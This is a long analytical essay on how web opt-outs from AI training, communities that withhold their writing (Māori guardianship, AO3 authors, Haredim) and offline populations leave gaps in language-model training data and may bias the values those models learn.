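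The announcements do not bind the companies. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the plan a "voluntary effort". The specification, Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, more than a thousand arrive each year, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Cooper thinks the draft may still become the standard in practice because the largest search and AI companies support it. Most of the biggest American and European model developers have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to follow the machine-readable preferences that sites express.

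The token covers only training, and Cooper considers the lack of an equivalent for search a notable gap, since Google and Microsoft run almost the entire web search market. A simple way to allow search and refuse training would have reassured owners who fear disappearing from results. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google will treat the token as a block on Google-Extended unless the site has a separate rule for that name. A site that refuses training will therefore also no longer be cited by Gemini's apps, though its ranking in Google's search results won't change. Microsoft offers separate settings for training and grounding.

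Common Crawl was not one of the four organizations. A site that adds the token without also blocking CCBot could stay in the archive, and a developer that builds its corpus from the archive would itself have to look up the site's preference. Keeping the refused pages in a public archive would help researchers, who could compare them with the pages that developers keep.

### The early audits

After OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, the number of websites opting out of AI training grew quickly. By the end of that year, 48 percent of the leading news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to a Reuters Institute factsheet that Lawenda cites.

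*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad audit of opt-outs from AI training. It examined about 14,000 websites that supply three AI training corpora, and found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains that contribute the most tokens, but on only 3.4 percent of a random sample of domains. By April 2024, the restrictions covered 5 to 7 percent of the tokens in major web corpora.

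These figures date from a period when opting out of AI training was new and mostly a concern of large publishers. They also come from sites already in a training corpus. Neither the audit nor later studies of popular websites could show how often ordinary sites opt out, or who makes that decision.

### Who sets the signal in five countries

In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded from July to September. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3 percent) had an opt-out. National rates ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Poland's rate isn't directly comparable with the others because its list of domains also drew on older crawls and on links. A site counted as opting out if it named an AI crawler and barred it from the whole site, or if it explicitly refused AI training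 in some other way. Rules that bar all crawlers didn't count because they don't mention AI use. Including them would raise the national rates to between 1.19 and 4.03 percent.

Lawenda then asked who had written each signal. Many website owners never touch their robots.txt, because the company that hosts the site or runs its shop software generates the file. Lawenda compared the files with these vendors' known templates and looked for identical files across several sites. Vendors' default settings produced 78 percent of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71 percent on the Slovak list, and 15 to 20 percent on the other three.

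Comparing vendors that opt their customers out of AI training by default with vendors that leave the choice to customers clearly shows the effect of the default.

| Vendor | Starting position | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (online shops, Poland) | Refuses AI crawlers | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (online shops, Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary) | Refuses AI training | 60.3% to 67.0% |
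| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace (website builder) | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

Shoptet's setting was only weeks old. In archived copies of 25 of its shops, the opt-out appeared on 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that the company released it to all shops at once. Without the largest source of opt-outs in each country, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 percent and the Slovak rate from 2.94 to 0.88 percent. The choice of platform statistically accounts for 90 percent of the gap between the Czech and German rates and 84 percent of the gap between the Slovak and German rates. Most of the difference between the Czech and German rates comes from one company's shop software, but a researcher who saw only the national rates might have concluded that Czechs distrust AI companies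 far more than Germans do.

Files that match no template and appear on only one site are the most likely to reflect a deliberate decision, but many of them also look machine-generated. Once Lawenda ignored trivial differences between files, such as the site's own name, only 0.23 to 0.44 percent of sites had a unique file with an opt-out. At most about one owner in 230 seems to have written a refusal from scratch. Other owners chose to opt out by turning on a setting or copying a list of crawlers.

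Popular sites opt out more often. About 1 percent of the sites in each country appear on Tranco, a ranking of the million or so most visited websites, and these opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Of the 131 German sites among the world's top 10,000, 31 percent opted out. Large sites may have lawyers and technical staff, or content that AI developers want more, while small sites may prefer to stay visible to AI assistants. Lawenda did not measure resources or preferences, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

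All these rates come from lists of domains that Common Crawl had reached, and a site that blocks CCBot rarely gets onto such a list, so the rates probably understate how many sites opt out. To measure the error, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the complete Slovak registry. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30 percent opted out (95 percent confidence interval, 3.87 to 4.78 percent). The rate was 2.94 percent for domains on Common Crawl's list and 4.78 percent for those missing from it.

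Lawenda concludes that lists derived from Common Crawl understate the Slovak opt-out rate by about a third. Nearly all of the difference comes from sites that block CCBot. Opt-outs that don't mention CCBot were about as common on the Slovak list as off it, and the small remaining difference could be chance. Vendor defaults account for only 30 percent of opt-outs in the registry sample, against 71 percent on the list, because shops on the big platforms are well represented in Common Crawl and owners who block CCBot are not. Studies based on Common Crawl are therefore most likely to overlook the opt-outs that site owners chose deliberately.

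The counts look sound. Labels assigned by a language model without access to the results matched the classification for 299 of 300 test sites. The study can't detect network-level blocking, which leaves no trace in the files, so the true number of refusals is probably higher. Lawenda formed the hypotheses after a first look at the data. The random sample required a full registry, which only Slovakia publishes.

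### Reputable news and misinformation

Opt-outs would affect a model's values more if the sites that opt out publish systematically different material from those that don't. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for a difference in reliability, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that grades news outlets by hand. They compared 3,369 sites rated high for factual reporting and credibility with 710 rated low on both, and requested each site's robots.txt from seven places around the world.

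Among sites with a valid file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites mentioned 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and the misinformation sites fewer than one. Archived files show that the share of reputable sites barring an AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent by May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites stayed below 10 percent. According to Lawenda's summary of the study, popularity alone does not explain the gap.

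Some misinformation sites block crawlers at the network level. About 10 percent blocked both of the Anthropic crawler names that the study tried, compared with 17 percent of the reputable sites. Among the sites that blocked both names, nearly half of the reputable ones had a matching rule in robots.txt, but fewer than 2 percent of the misinformation ones did. Some of this blocking may come from general security settings rather than a decision about AI.

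Opt-outs can greatly change the mix of news in training data. Misinformation sites made up 17 percent of the 3,971 sites that were online. If a developer dropped every site that bars any AI crawler, 2,018 would remain, and 31 percent of them would be misinformation sites. The change would be smaller for any single developer, since most sites bar some crawlers and not others. The calculation also counts a national newspaper and a tiny blog equally, and an outside organization chose which outlets to rate. Still, opt-outs clearly raise the share of misinformation sites, and they could raise the share of state-controlled media in the same way if independent outlets refuse and state outlets don't.

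A credibility rating does not directly measure moral outlook. The reputable group contained only outlets that the raters placed near the political center or labeled pro-science. The comparison shows that careful reporting is leaving the pool of training data faster than careless reporting, but it does not show whether the departing outlets hold different views on family, religion or authority.

### What a model loses

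To measure how opt-outs affect a model, Fan and colleagues trained one with text from sites that opt out and one without it. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl, and removed every document from sites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers in January 2025. This reduced the number of tokens by 8 percent. The sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and technology, and health. The share of news articles and science pages fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the overall mix of topics and formats barely changed.

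By the bias formula for fixed groups, losing 8 percent of the text can shift the average view by at most eight percentage points, and only if all the missing text takes one side and all the remaining text takes the other. With a more plausible difference of 20 points between the missing and remaining text, the average would shift by 1.6 points. For topics dominated by sites that opt out, such as court reporting or clinical advice, the missing share and the possible shift could both be much larger.

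Fan and colleagues define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on a full corpus and an otherwise identical model trained on a compliant version, which leaves out websites that opt out. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and tested them on ten standard benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5 percent, and the compliant model averaged 42.8 percent. When they also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed another 4 percent of the tokens, the average was 42.6 percent. They attribute the small effect to republished articles and to other sites that report the same facts.

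The averages hide some noise in the individual test scores. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the compliant model scored 57.5 percent and the other model 52.2 percent. Training on less text is unlikely to have made the model better at this. Each score comes from a single trained model, so differences of a point or two on one test mean little, and a small loss of knowledge could go unnoticed.

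On a separate set of factual questions, the compliant model did do worse with facts that come from tables and lists, and at resisting false claims written to deceive language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that news articles help a model resist such claims, and that news publishers are among those most likely to opt out, but they did not test this explanation directly. If they are right, a developer that respects opt-outs would lose text that helps a model reject falsehoods while keeping most of the sites that spread them. FineWeb-Edu's filter for educational text probably removes many of those sites, so the effect might be larger in a less filtered corpus.

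Medical text also mattered, at least late in training. The researchers took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more. Adding medical pages from sites that opted out raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 percent on questions from biomedical research papers, and from 44.5 to 46.9 percent on public health and science questions. Adding news from sites that opted out did not consistently raise scores.

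All of these tests have correct answers, so they measure knowledge and reasoning, not values. Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations, comes closest to testing values. The compliant model scored 41.5 percent on it, and the other model scored 40.4 percent. A model can learn the result of an election equally well without newspapers, because many other sites repeat it, but there may be fewer substitutes for the way an editorial page argues about the result.

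Researchers could extend the experiment to values by giving both models the same World Values Survey questions and comparing their answers with the public's. This would take much less computation than training the two models. However, models this small answer such questions erratically before post-training, so a convincing test would need larger models and several training runs of each kind.

### Refusals that reach back in time

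Apertus's developers also used Fan and colleagues' method of removing pages to respect opt-outs, and some researchers worked on both projects. EPFL, ETH Zürich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released this open model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers checked which sites barred AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from older crawls too. If a newspaper first barred AI crawlers in 2024, they would also have removed its articles from a 2015 crawl, even though the newspaper allowed the crawl at the time.

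Applying opt-outs to existing copies is closer to what owners presumably want, since few would refuse future copying while approving of the copies already made. It also makes absences longer, because one decision removes everything a site ever published, including work by people who left years earlier. If a village association let its domain lapse and a shop bought it, the shop's robots.txt would govern the association's old pages. A vendor's new default could remove the old pages of thousands of domains without anyone checking what they contained.

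A developer can delete a site's old pages after the site opts out, but can't recover pages that the crawler skipped during an opt-out the site has since lifted.

### Whose outlook an opt-out reflects

The most obvious reason opting out might reflect a site owner's outlook is distrust of AI companies, perhaps along with other attitudes that tend to accompany it. Lawenda's results weaken this link, because a shopkeeper who has never opened the settings page has not expressed distrust. Lawenda calls opt-outs that site owners did not set themselves "delegated consent". Whether they legally count as the rightholder's decision is still an open question in Europe.

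Suppose that Czech site owners who opt out deliberately are 40 percentage points more likely than others to distrust AI companies, and that those who opt out by default are no different from the rest. If 78 percent of opt-outs are defaults, owners who opt out are on average only 8.8 points more likely to distrust AI companies. Removing the 3.82 percent of sites that opt out would lower measured distrust by about a third of a point. If every opt-out were deliberate, it would fall by 1.5 points.

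When a platform opts its sites out of AI training by default, whether a site is missing from the data depends on its owner's choice of platform, which researchers can observe. Shops on other platforms can then stand in for the missing ones if their owners hold similar views. Sites whose owners opt out deliberately are more likely to be "missing not at random," because the decision can depend on the owner's views.

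But counting sites probably overstates how much defaults matter to a corpus. Online shops mostly publish product descriptions, which contain few moral arguments, and Shoptet's customers rarely appear among popular sites. The domains that supply the most text refuse far more often than average, and the popular sites in Lawenda's data that refused mostly did so without vendor templates. Organizations that chose to withhold their text may therefore account for a larger share of the missing tokens than of the missing sites, and a still larger share of the missing arguments about how to live.

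Even a deliberate decision to opt out may reveal little about the people whose words are excluded. A publisher can block AI crawlers because it hopes to sell a license, because it is suing a developer, or because its competitors have done so. Its robots.txt file excludes columnists who admire AI and those who fear it, as well as readers who wrote letters and people whom reporters quoted. The publisher's motive explains why the text is missing, but the size of any bias depends on what all these people said.

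None of these studies compared the moral views on pages that opt out of AI training with those on pages that allow it, although people can still read most of the opted-out pages. The evidence so far suggests that opt-outs remove a modest share of web text, concentrated in news, science and health, but their effect on the values models learn is unknown. A decision to withhold speech is likely to be more closely linked to values when a community makes it together, because its reasons may come directly from those values.

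## Communities that keep their speech off the open web

A community can also decide together to keep its words from AI developers, or to keep its members off much of the internet. These decisions tend to come from its views on who owns knowledge, what should stay private and how far to live apart from the wider society. A model would need the community's text to learn those views, so people who appear in the data may be poor substitutes for those who don't.

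### Māori speech under guardianship

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous communities have an inherent right to govern data about their lands, cultures and knowledge. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for putting this into practice: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on how academic literature represents Indigenous knowledge, treats the principles as protection against misappropriation. The principles do not forbid sharing, but *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2023) explains that any use of the data should bring the community tangible benefits, such as better decision-making.

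The tribes of New Zealand's far north set up Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster, more than 30 years ago to revive the Māori language, which the government had suppressed for decades. By 2017 it had digitized thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. It has turned down companies that wanted to buy recordings and builds its own pronunciation and transcription tools instead.

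Te Hiku Media sets its terms in a Kaitiakitanga license, named after the Māori word for guardianship. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes the version that covers Te Hiku's speech-processing service. Outside developers must sign a binding agreement not to use the service for surveillance, for mining Māori data or for building Māori corpora. Similarly, nobody may use Te Hiku's transcription tool to build Māori datasets or language models. The license therefore prohibits developers from turning Māori speech into training text.

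People will still contribute when their own organization sets the terms. More than 2,500 people signed up within ten days to read phrases aloud for Te Hiku, giving it over 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The license allowed the recordings to be used only for the benefit of the Māori people.

Kukutai writes that many Māori regard genealogy as sacred. The Māori company Āhau has built an app in which families record their ancestry. The app encrypts the records and stores them on the family's own devices or on a computer that belongs to the kinship group. Āhau keeps no copy, so web crawlers can't find the records and developers can't license them from a central archive.

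### Stories behind a login

Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a nonprofit website where fans publish stories about characters from existing books, films and shows. On December 1, 2022, a Reddit user warned that an AI writing tool had drawn on AO3's stories. Many authors then began to lock their work, according to *AO3 & AI Generated Content*, an entry on Fanlore, a wiki about fan communities. Only logged-in users can open a locked story, so an ordinary crawler can't copy it.

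Later that month the Organization for Transformative Works, the archive's parent body, asked Common Crawl to stop visiting the site. In *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, the organization recommends locking stories as partial protection and admits that it cannot remove stories from existing datasets. Unlike most forums, the archive lets each author withhold individual stories, whatever the site as a whole decides.

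A second wave of locking followed in April 2025, when nyuuzyou, a user of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, posted a copy of AO3 there. *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* says the copy held about 12.6 million publicly accessible works. Hugging Face soon disabled the dataset after receiving takedown notices, but Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* reports that a copy stayed up on the user's own website. The scrape had missed locked stories, which gave other authors a reason to lock theirs, though it is unclear how many have done so.

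Surveys suggest that most writers and artists object to the terms on which developers use their work, and that fewer object to any use at all. *FicSim* (2025) cites a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, in which 96 percent of respondents opposed AI training on their work without consent. About 2,400 members took part, and those angriest about AI had the most reason to respond, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

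*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) analyzes answers from about 250 artists, 81 percent of whom wanted developers to disclose in detail which works they train on. When asked what compensation would be fair, 20 percent said they would donate their work, and another 22 percent wanted no payment as long as nobody used the work for profit. Only 10 percent rejected every compensation option listed. For *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (2025), Gero, Desai and colleagues interviewed 33 North American writers, including fan fiction writers, and found them more concerned about power imbalances than about the technology.

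How likely these people are to share their writing depends on who asks and what they offer. To collect AO3 stories for a dataset on literary similarity, *FicSim*'s researchers wrote to authors one by one, explained how they would use the stories, and let anyone withdraw later. Authors agreed to take part even though many fans were by then hostile to AI.

### Haredi limits on internet use

Some religious communities, including many Amish and many Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jewish ones, restrict how their members use the internet. About 1.45 million Haredim live in Israel, where they make up 14 percent of the population (Cahaner and Malach, *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, 2025). The Institute for Strategy and Haredi Policy's *State of Haredi Society Annual Report* (2026) compares their 2024 internet use, excluding smartphones, with that of other groups.

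| Measure | Haredim | Other Jews | Arabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 68% | 93% | 80% |
| People who use it daily or almost daily | 44% | 86% | 71% |
| Families with a home connection | 53% | 94% | 81% |
| Use of discussion groups and social networks | 14% | 75% | 68% |

The last row matters most for a training corpus because it covers places where people write about their lives. Haredim are about a fifth as likely as other Jews to use them. (The institute sometimes describes the 14 percent as a share of all Haredim and sometimes as a share of those online. If it is a share of those online, only about one in ten Haredim takes part.) Many more Haredim use the internet for email or government services, which leave no public text.

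Poverty cannot explain most of this. In 2024 the poverty rate was 38 percent among both Haredim and Arabs, yet Arabs were nearly five times as likely to use discussion groups and social networks. The institute attributes Haredi caution about the internet to fear of content that conflicts with the community's values, worry that outside influences will erode its boundaries, and the belief that browsing for leisure takes time from Torah study. Many Haredi schools admit children only if their parents declare that they have no computer at home. Haredim who go online often use a workplace computer or a supervised internet room in their neighborhood.

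These limits are loosening. Cahaner and Malach put Haredi internet use at 28 percent in 2008 and 69 percent now. Internet Society's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022) describes a telephone survey of 795 Haredim that found about 80 percent were already online, so the estimate depends partly on how researchers ask. But this growth may not produce much more Haredi text, since it has come mainly from work, study and public services.

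### Why the missing views probably differ

Suppose 70 percent of a community's members believe that its traditional stories belong to everyone in it, and 30 percent believe each storyteller may share them freely. If 2 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second post stories on the open web, only 19 percent of those who post will believe in collective ownership. If a developer noticed how little text the community had and counted each of its pages ten times, that would not change this share, but it would make the minority's view more prominent in the data as a whole.

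Members' views on ownership affect whether they post, so the data on those views are missing not at random. The few who post could still represent the community fairly on unrelated matters, perhaps including how to raise children.

The same problem arises when a developer uses one community's data to represent another. Two Indigenous peoples may have languages of similar size and similar histories of colonization, but one may publish its recordings while the other keeps them under guardianship. If they chose differently because their views on ownership differ, the first people's recordings will misrepresent the second people's views.

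There is little direct evidence that groups that refuse to supply text hold particular values. *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a preliminary study of queer and disabled fiction writers, found them "remarkably uniform" in their pessimism about generative AI. All regarded any use of a language model as plagiarism. This is consistent with a link between a group's outlook and its willingness to supply text. But the study had no results yet from a control group, so these writers may be no more opposed to generative AI than other writers.

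Green (2022), in *Survey*, reports that Litvaks use the internet more than Hasidic or Sephardic Haredim. Yet the Litvak stream has the strongest ideal of lifelong religious study, and only 46 percent of its men are employed, the lowest share in any stream. One possible reason for the higher internet use is that 83 percent of Litvak women have jobs, often as the family's main earner. A household can hold strict views and still need a connection for work, so internet use is only a rough guide to religious conviction.

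### Leaks, dissenters and public statements

Refusal often fails to keep a community's words out of training data. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. That included 1,381 hours of Māori, according to The Japan Times (2023), which is 0.2 percent of the total but more than four times what volunteers recorded for Te Hiku in its ten-day campaign. A developer can therefore obtain a lot of Māori speech without the guardians' consent, though not necessarily the kind elders recorded in Te Hiku's archive.

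Fan fiction left clearer traces in a finished model. A writing tool built on GPT-3 could reproduce the conventions of the "Omegaverse", a kind of erotic fan fiction whose vocabulary rarely appears outside fan communities. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* describes how people concluded from this that the training data included sites such as AO3. The case suggests that a model can learn a small community's conventions from the community's own text, though that is different from adopting its writers' moral views. The model might not have learned this genre if every author had locked their stories from the start.

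Members of these communities also disagree with one another. In an interview that caused an uproar among fans in May 2023, Betsy Rosenblatt, who chaired the Organization for Transformative Works' legal committee, said that learning from works like fan fiction would teach machines a more "contemporary, broad, inclusive, and diverse set of ideas". Some fans called this a betrayal, while others thought the quarrel was overblown. The organization wants writers to be able to opt out, yet it accepts AI-generated stories on the archive. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined people's requests to chatbots and classified about half of those for fiction as fan fiction, so many people who enjoy the genre evidently don't mind using AI for it. Haredim also disagree about using the internet. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Two Thirds of Ultra-Orthodox Are Online* divides them into three groups by their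 approach to it, and only the most conservative group still boycotts it.

Such disagreement means that a developer cannot treat a community's official position as the view of all its members. But it doesn't remove the bias. If mostly dissenters publish, their pages produce the same distortion as in the storyteller example.

A stronger objection is that communities explain their refusals in public. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* explains guardianship in plain English on a public website. AO3's announcement about scraping drew 862 comments, many from people defending an author's right to withhold their work. A model could learn from such pages that Māori organizations value collective control and that many fans insist on consent. The principle behind a refusal may therefore be one of the community's best-documented values.

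These statements leave out how people apply the principle in ordinary life. An elder may explain to a grandchild why one song is for funerals only, or two cousins may argue over whether to lend a recording to a school. A model whose training data included the license but not these conversations could state the rule but would have little basis for judging the exceptions. The statements also come from organizations and the members most eager to argue. Refusal therefore probably distorts what a model learns about everyday judgment more than what it learns about declared principles, though no study has measured either effect.

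Researchers could partly test whether open stories on AO3 can stand in for locked ones by comparing their tags. Authors on the site tag their stories in detail for relationships and themes, and the archive allows academics to collect these tags, so a researcher with an account could compare the two groups. Similar tags would suggest that the open stories are representative, at least on the subjects that tags cover.

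### Data strikes

In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data to pressure a company whose systems depend on it to change its behavior. Vincent, Hecht and Sen tested the idea in *Data Strikes* for systems such as film recommenders. Quartz reported their estimate that crippling Netflix's recommendations would take 30 percent of its users, or about 55 million people.

*Data Leverage* (2020) suggests recruiting the heaviest users, because their data have an outsized influence on a system. It also points out that deleting old data achieves little unless the company has to retrain or delete the models that learned from it.

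Related research covers groups that alter their data instead of withholding it. Karan and Vincent (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, found that poor coordination could cut such a group's success rate from 100 percent to just under 60 percent. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) found that success depends on a group's absolute size as well as its share of users, so a very large platform may be easier to influence than its size suggests. These results don't apply directly to data strikes, because withholding data can't teach a model something specific the way altering it can.

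The experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that a strike against a language model would need many people, because removing 8 percent of a corpus left average test scores unchanged. Simulations of film recommendations cannot settle how many. A small community has more leverage over a product that needs something only that community can supply, such as recordings of fluent Māori speakers.

Tribes, congregations and many fans have an advantage over Netflix subscribers because they already see themselves as communities. In MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021), a researcher named Alkhatib explains that people who use a service for a few seconds rarely see themselves as a lasting community, which makes sustained action hard. Communities can also give their data to someone else. *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*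 (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) proposes that users support a company's competitor this way, and the volunteers who recorded phrases for Te Hiku did something similar.

A strike removes some text by the company's critics from the corpus even if the company never gives in. A protest against the power of AI companies could therefore make a model's output slightly less critical of that power.

### The case for refusing

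Te Hiku acknowledges in its license that public tools and data are valuable, but argues that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from them. If it opened its data to everyone, it argues, better-funded outsiders would build products from the data and sell them back to Māori. Te Hiku writes that by doing so "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

After OpenAI released Whisper, members of Te Hiku's Papa Reo language project responded with *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). They asked where OpenAI had obtained Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to build something from the data and release the result (quoted in Willison, 2023, *8th February 2023*). On this view, putting audio on a website does not make it available for every purpose.

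Kukutai explains that individual consent isn't enough because a company can draw conclusions about a whole group from the data of a few members, so one person's permission affects people who never gave theirs. She describes data as a modern *taonga*, or treasure, and New Zealand's founding treaty upholds Māori authority over taonga. The country's privacy law doesn't recognize collective rights, and she argues that communities may be the best defense against misuse.

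Fan writers argue less from ownership, since their characters often belong to someone else, and more from the relationship between writer and work. One AO3 author, RaraeAves, wrote on Hugging Face that people write these stories out of love and mainly for themselves, and that scraping treats them as something to collect. RaraeAves added that restricting access means "you see your work as more than just a commodity". Other fans wanted developers to ask permission first, because an opt-out leaves the burden on writers, some of whom have died or never heard of the scraping.

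Haredi objections to the internet have little to do with AI. According to the institute, the community sees an internet connection at home as a threat to the purity of the household and the education of its children. A parent who keeps the internet out for that reason has not weighed the effect on language models, and would probably consider it a minor drawback.

Refusal can harm the communities themselves. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) describes a continuing tension between keeping sovereignty over language data and using technology that could help revive a language. A widely used model that works poorly in Māori may lead young speakers to use English instead. Te Hiku responds by building its own tools, but a community with fewer speakers or less money may not be able to. Even so, someone who accepts the case for refusal would not regard the missing text as a defect that developers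 are automatically entitled to fix.

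## People who are offline or do not publish

Many people are missing from web text even though they never refused to contribute to it. Some can't afford a phone, and others read the web every day but never post. Their absence is less directly tied to their values than a community's refusal is, so similar people who do publish might represent them fairly well. Researchers can partly test this by visiting people without internet access and asking them the same questions they ask internet users.

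### Who is offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet, while 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). The regional figures in this table come from Life.ru's *Четверть человечества до сих пор живёт без интернета* (2026), a Russian news report on the same estimates.

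| Comparison | Higher internet use | Lower internet use |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men, 79% | Women, 74% |
| Age | 15 to 24, 86% | All other ages, 74% |
| Residence | Urban, 82% | Rural, 63% |
| Country's income | High, 93% | Low, 32% |
| Region | Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States, 87% to 93% | Africa, 42% |

Rural people are about twice as likely as urban people to be offline, and people in low-income countries are nearly ten times as likely as people in high-income ones. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) gives the previous year's share of people online as 77 percent in Asia-Pacific, 70 percent in the Arab States and only 36 percent in Africa. Some of Africa's apparent gain may come from better estimates, because ITU revises its numbers as new data arrive.

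The regional averages hide large differences between cities and rural areas. City dwellers in Africa were 2.6 times as likely as rural people to use the internet, compared with 1.1 times in Europe, according to ITU's *The urban-rural divide remains wide in regions with low penetration* (2025). An African village is therefore much more likely than a European one to have hardly anyone online to describe life there.

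Most of the 2 billion people who are offline live within range of a mobile network. Networks that are 3G or better cover 97 percent of the world's population, so at most about one in eight offline people lives beyond them. Cost is one obstacle. The median price of a mobile data plan is 1.2 percent of national income per person worldwide, but 6.1 percent in the least developed countries. Other people lack the skills to use the internet or don't want it, so ITU treats 95 percent use as universal.

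Mobile broadband covers 92 percent of Africa's population, but only 28 percent use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa*. ITU counts 42 percent of Africans as internet users, so many of them probably share a phone or go online some other way, though the two estimates may define use differently. People who borrow a phone for an hour can check a price or send a message, but they are unlikely to keep a blog.

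### Reading without posting

Most people online publish very little. Pew Research Center (2024) found that the most active quarter of American adults on TikTok produced 98 percent of the group's public videos. According to The Hill's *One-fourth of TikTok users responsible for nearly all content*, 60 percent of users had never posted a public video, and the typical poster had put up six. Pew had earlier found that posting was similarly concentrated on Twitter, where most posts are text.

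A training corpus also contains news, reference works and company websites, which these figures don't cover. Such pages usually take more time, skill or money to produce than a short post, so an equally small share of people may write most of them.

The effects of unequal access and unequal posting multiply. If about a quarter of users produced almost everything online, as on TikTok, the producers would be about 23 of every 100 people in high-income countries, where 93 are online, and 8 of every 100 in low-income countries, where 32 are. The real gap could be wider, because the average mobile broadband subscription carries about six times as much data in high-income countries as in low-income ones.

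Active users also influence whether developers keep pages that other people wrote. According to Baack, the developers of Pile-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl, trained a classifier to favor pages similar to those that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. People who never used Reddit had no say in that standard. Baack considers upvotes a poor measure of quality, partly because Reddit's users are largely alike.

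Some people who could take part online choose not to. Rembser (2026) reports that 5 percent of Germans aged 18 to 74 don't use the internet, yet about 18 percent of the people who joined a German survey panel in 2023 chose to answer on paper. People aged 75 and over may account for part of the difference, but Germany has no official figure for how many of them don't use the internet.

### Conversations without a public address

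A message in a family's WhatsApp group has no web address, and the app encrypts it so that only members can read it. A closed Facebook group has an address, but only members can open it. Crawlers therefore can't collect what people write in either place, even if neighbors argue there every day about dowries or how to discipline children.

Some messages from private group chats reach the web when a member posts a screenshot or a journalist quotes them. These are unlikely to be typical, because people tend to share what is shocking or funny. People may also tell relatives things they would never publish under their own names. If so, public text overrepresents the views people are willing to defend in front of strangers, but this is hard to check because the messages are private.

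### Comparing internet users with non-users

In *Can Online Surveys Represent the Entire Population?*, Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2018) tested whether Germans who are offline think differently about education policy. They surveyed adults in 2017, when about 17 percent of the population was offline, questioning 3,699 internet users online and 382 non-users at home. They also questioned 622 internet users at home, which let them separate the effect of being offline from the effect of having an interviewer in the room.

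On 22 of 79 questions, non-users differed significantly from the internet users who answered online. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, region, family status and employment, differences remained on nine. Chance alone would produce about four such differences at the significance threshold they used.

The comparison between users and non-users who all answered at home covered eight questions, which the researchers picked because earlier surveys had shown large gaps on them. The two groups differed on five of the eight before adjustment and on none afterward, as one would expect if views were missing at random. But the groups were so small that the comparison could easily have missed a true gap of up to about six percentage points.

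Some gaps remained after adjustment, but they were between internet users who answered an interviewer at home and those who answered online. The two groups differed on four of the eight questions, with or without adjustment. Those four covered the grades people gave schools and their views on policies for educating refugees, the topic closest to a question of values. Grewenig and colleagues suspect that people give more socially acceptable answers when an interviewer is present.

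Recruitment may also have contributed. The internet users recruited at home were older and more often retired or ill than members of the online panel, and they may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. People who volunteer their opinions online may therefore be poor substitutes for other internet users with the same recorded characteristics. This matters for a corpus because web authors also volunteer what they write.

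The researchers also tested whether weighting could make up for leaving out non-users. They weighted the online answers to match the German population on basic traits and compared the averages with those from a survey that included non-users. The averages differed significantly on only two of the 79 questions. The gap was under one point on more than half of the questions and over three points on only four. The largest gap, 7.7 points, was on whether people saw themselves as winners of digitalization. That is a judgment about one's own life, not a moral position, and being offline probably affects it directly.

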